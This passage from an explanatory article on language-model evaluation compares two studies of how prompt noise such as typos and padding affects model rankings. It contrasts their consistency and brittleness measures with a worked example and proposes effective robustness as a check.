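Most of these changes in ranking may have been small. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. With typos, the average correlation was 0.95 when the prompt included worked examples, slightly less disruption than one swap, and 0.82 when it did not, equivalent to about three swaps. Padding with new lines disrupted the rankings most, with a correlation of 0.63 without examples.

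Some rankings would probably have changed without any noise. When two models score less than a point apart, repeating the clean test can reverse their order if their answers are partly random, and using a different sample of questions can reverse it even if they aren't. Romanou and colleagues don't report how often the ranking changes between repeated clean runs, so the 63% can't be compared with the rate expected by chance. The low correlations for padding are more convincing, because swaps between closely matched models would rarely reduce the correlation so much.

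### Where the two studies disagree

Many of the findings are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues count the questions on which a model always gives the same answer. Romanou and colleagues calculate the prompt's share of the variance. Suppose model P always gets 90% of the questions right and gets the other 10% right half the time. Model Q always gets 50% right, always gives the same wrong answer to 30%, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time:

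| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Consistency over 24 versions | 90% | 80% |
| Brittleness score | 53% | 21% |

P is more accurate and more consistent, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. But its brittleness score is two and a half times the other model's, because it has few errors of any other kind. Someone who saw only the brittleness scores would choose the other model, which has twice as many unstable questions.

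The studies also make different comparisons. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues get most of their variation from tasks that range from very easy to very hard, whereas Romanou and colleagues mainly compare models on the same tasks. Models can be more robust on easy tasks and still differ from each other in robustness on the same task. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of changing a prompt depends on the model, the data set and the type of change. Its data sets include questions about beliefs and values, which have no right answer, so accuracy can't predict robustness on them and consistency has to be measured directly.

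The main disagreement is over whether developers can rely on accuracy and skip the robustness test. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue reasonably that large failures under mild changes are unlikely on tasks that models have nearly mastered. But their results for the two gpt-oss models, and Romanou and colleagues' results for padding, show that equally accurate models can differ considerably in robustness. Neither study establishes how much of this applies to random typos, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't use any, and Romanou and colleagues found no clear differences between models under changes to words.

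Testers could use effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues used for image classifiers, to check whether noise scores add anything to clean accuracy. They would fit a trend line to many models' scores on clean and mistyped versions of the same questions, see which models score above it, and then repeat the measurement with new typos and different questions. If the same models stay above the trend, the noise test provides information that clean accuracy doesn't. If their advantage disappears, it was probably chance.
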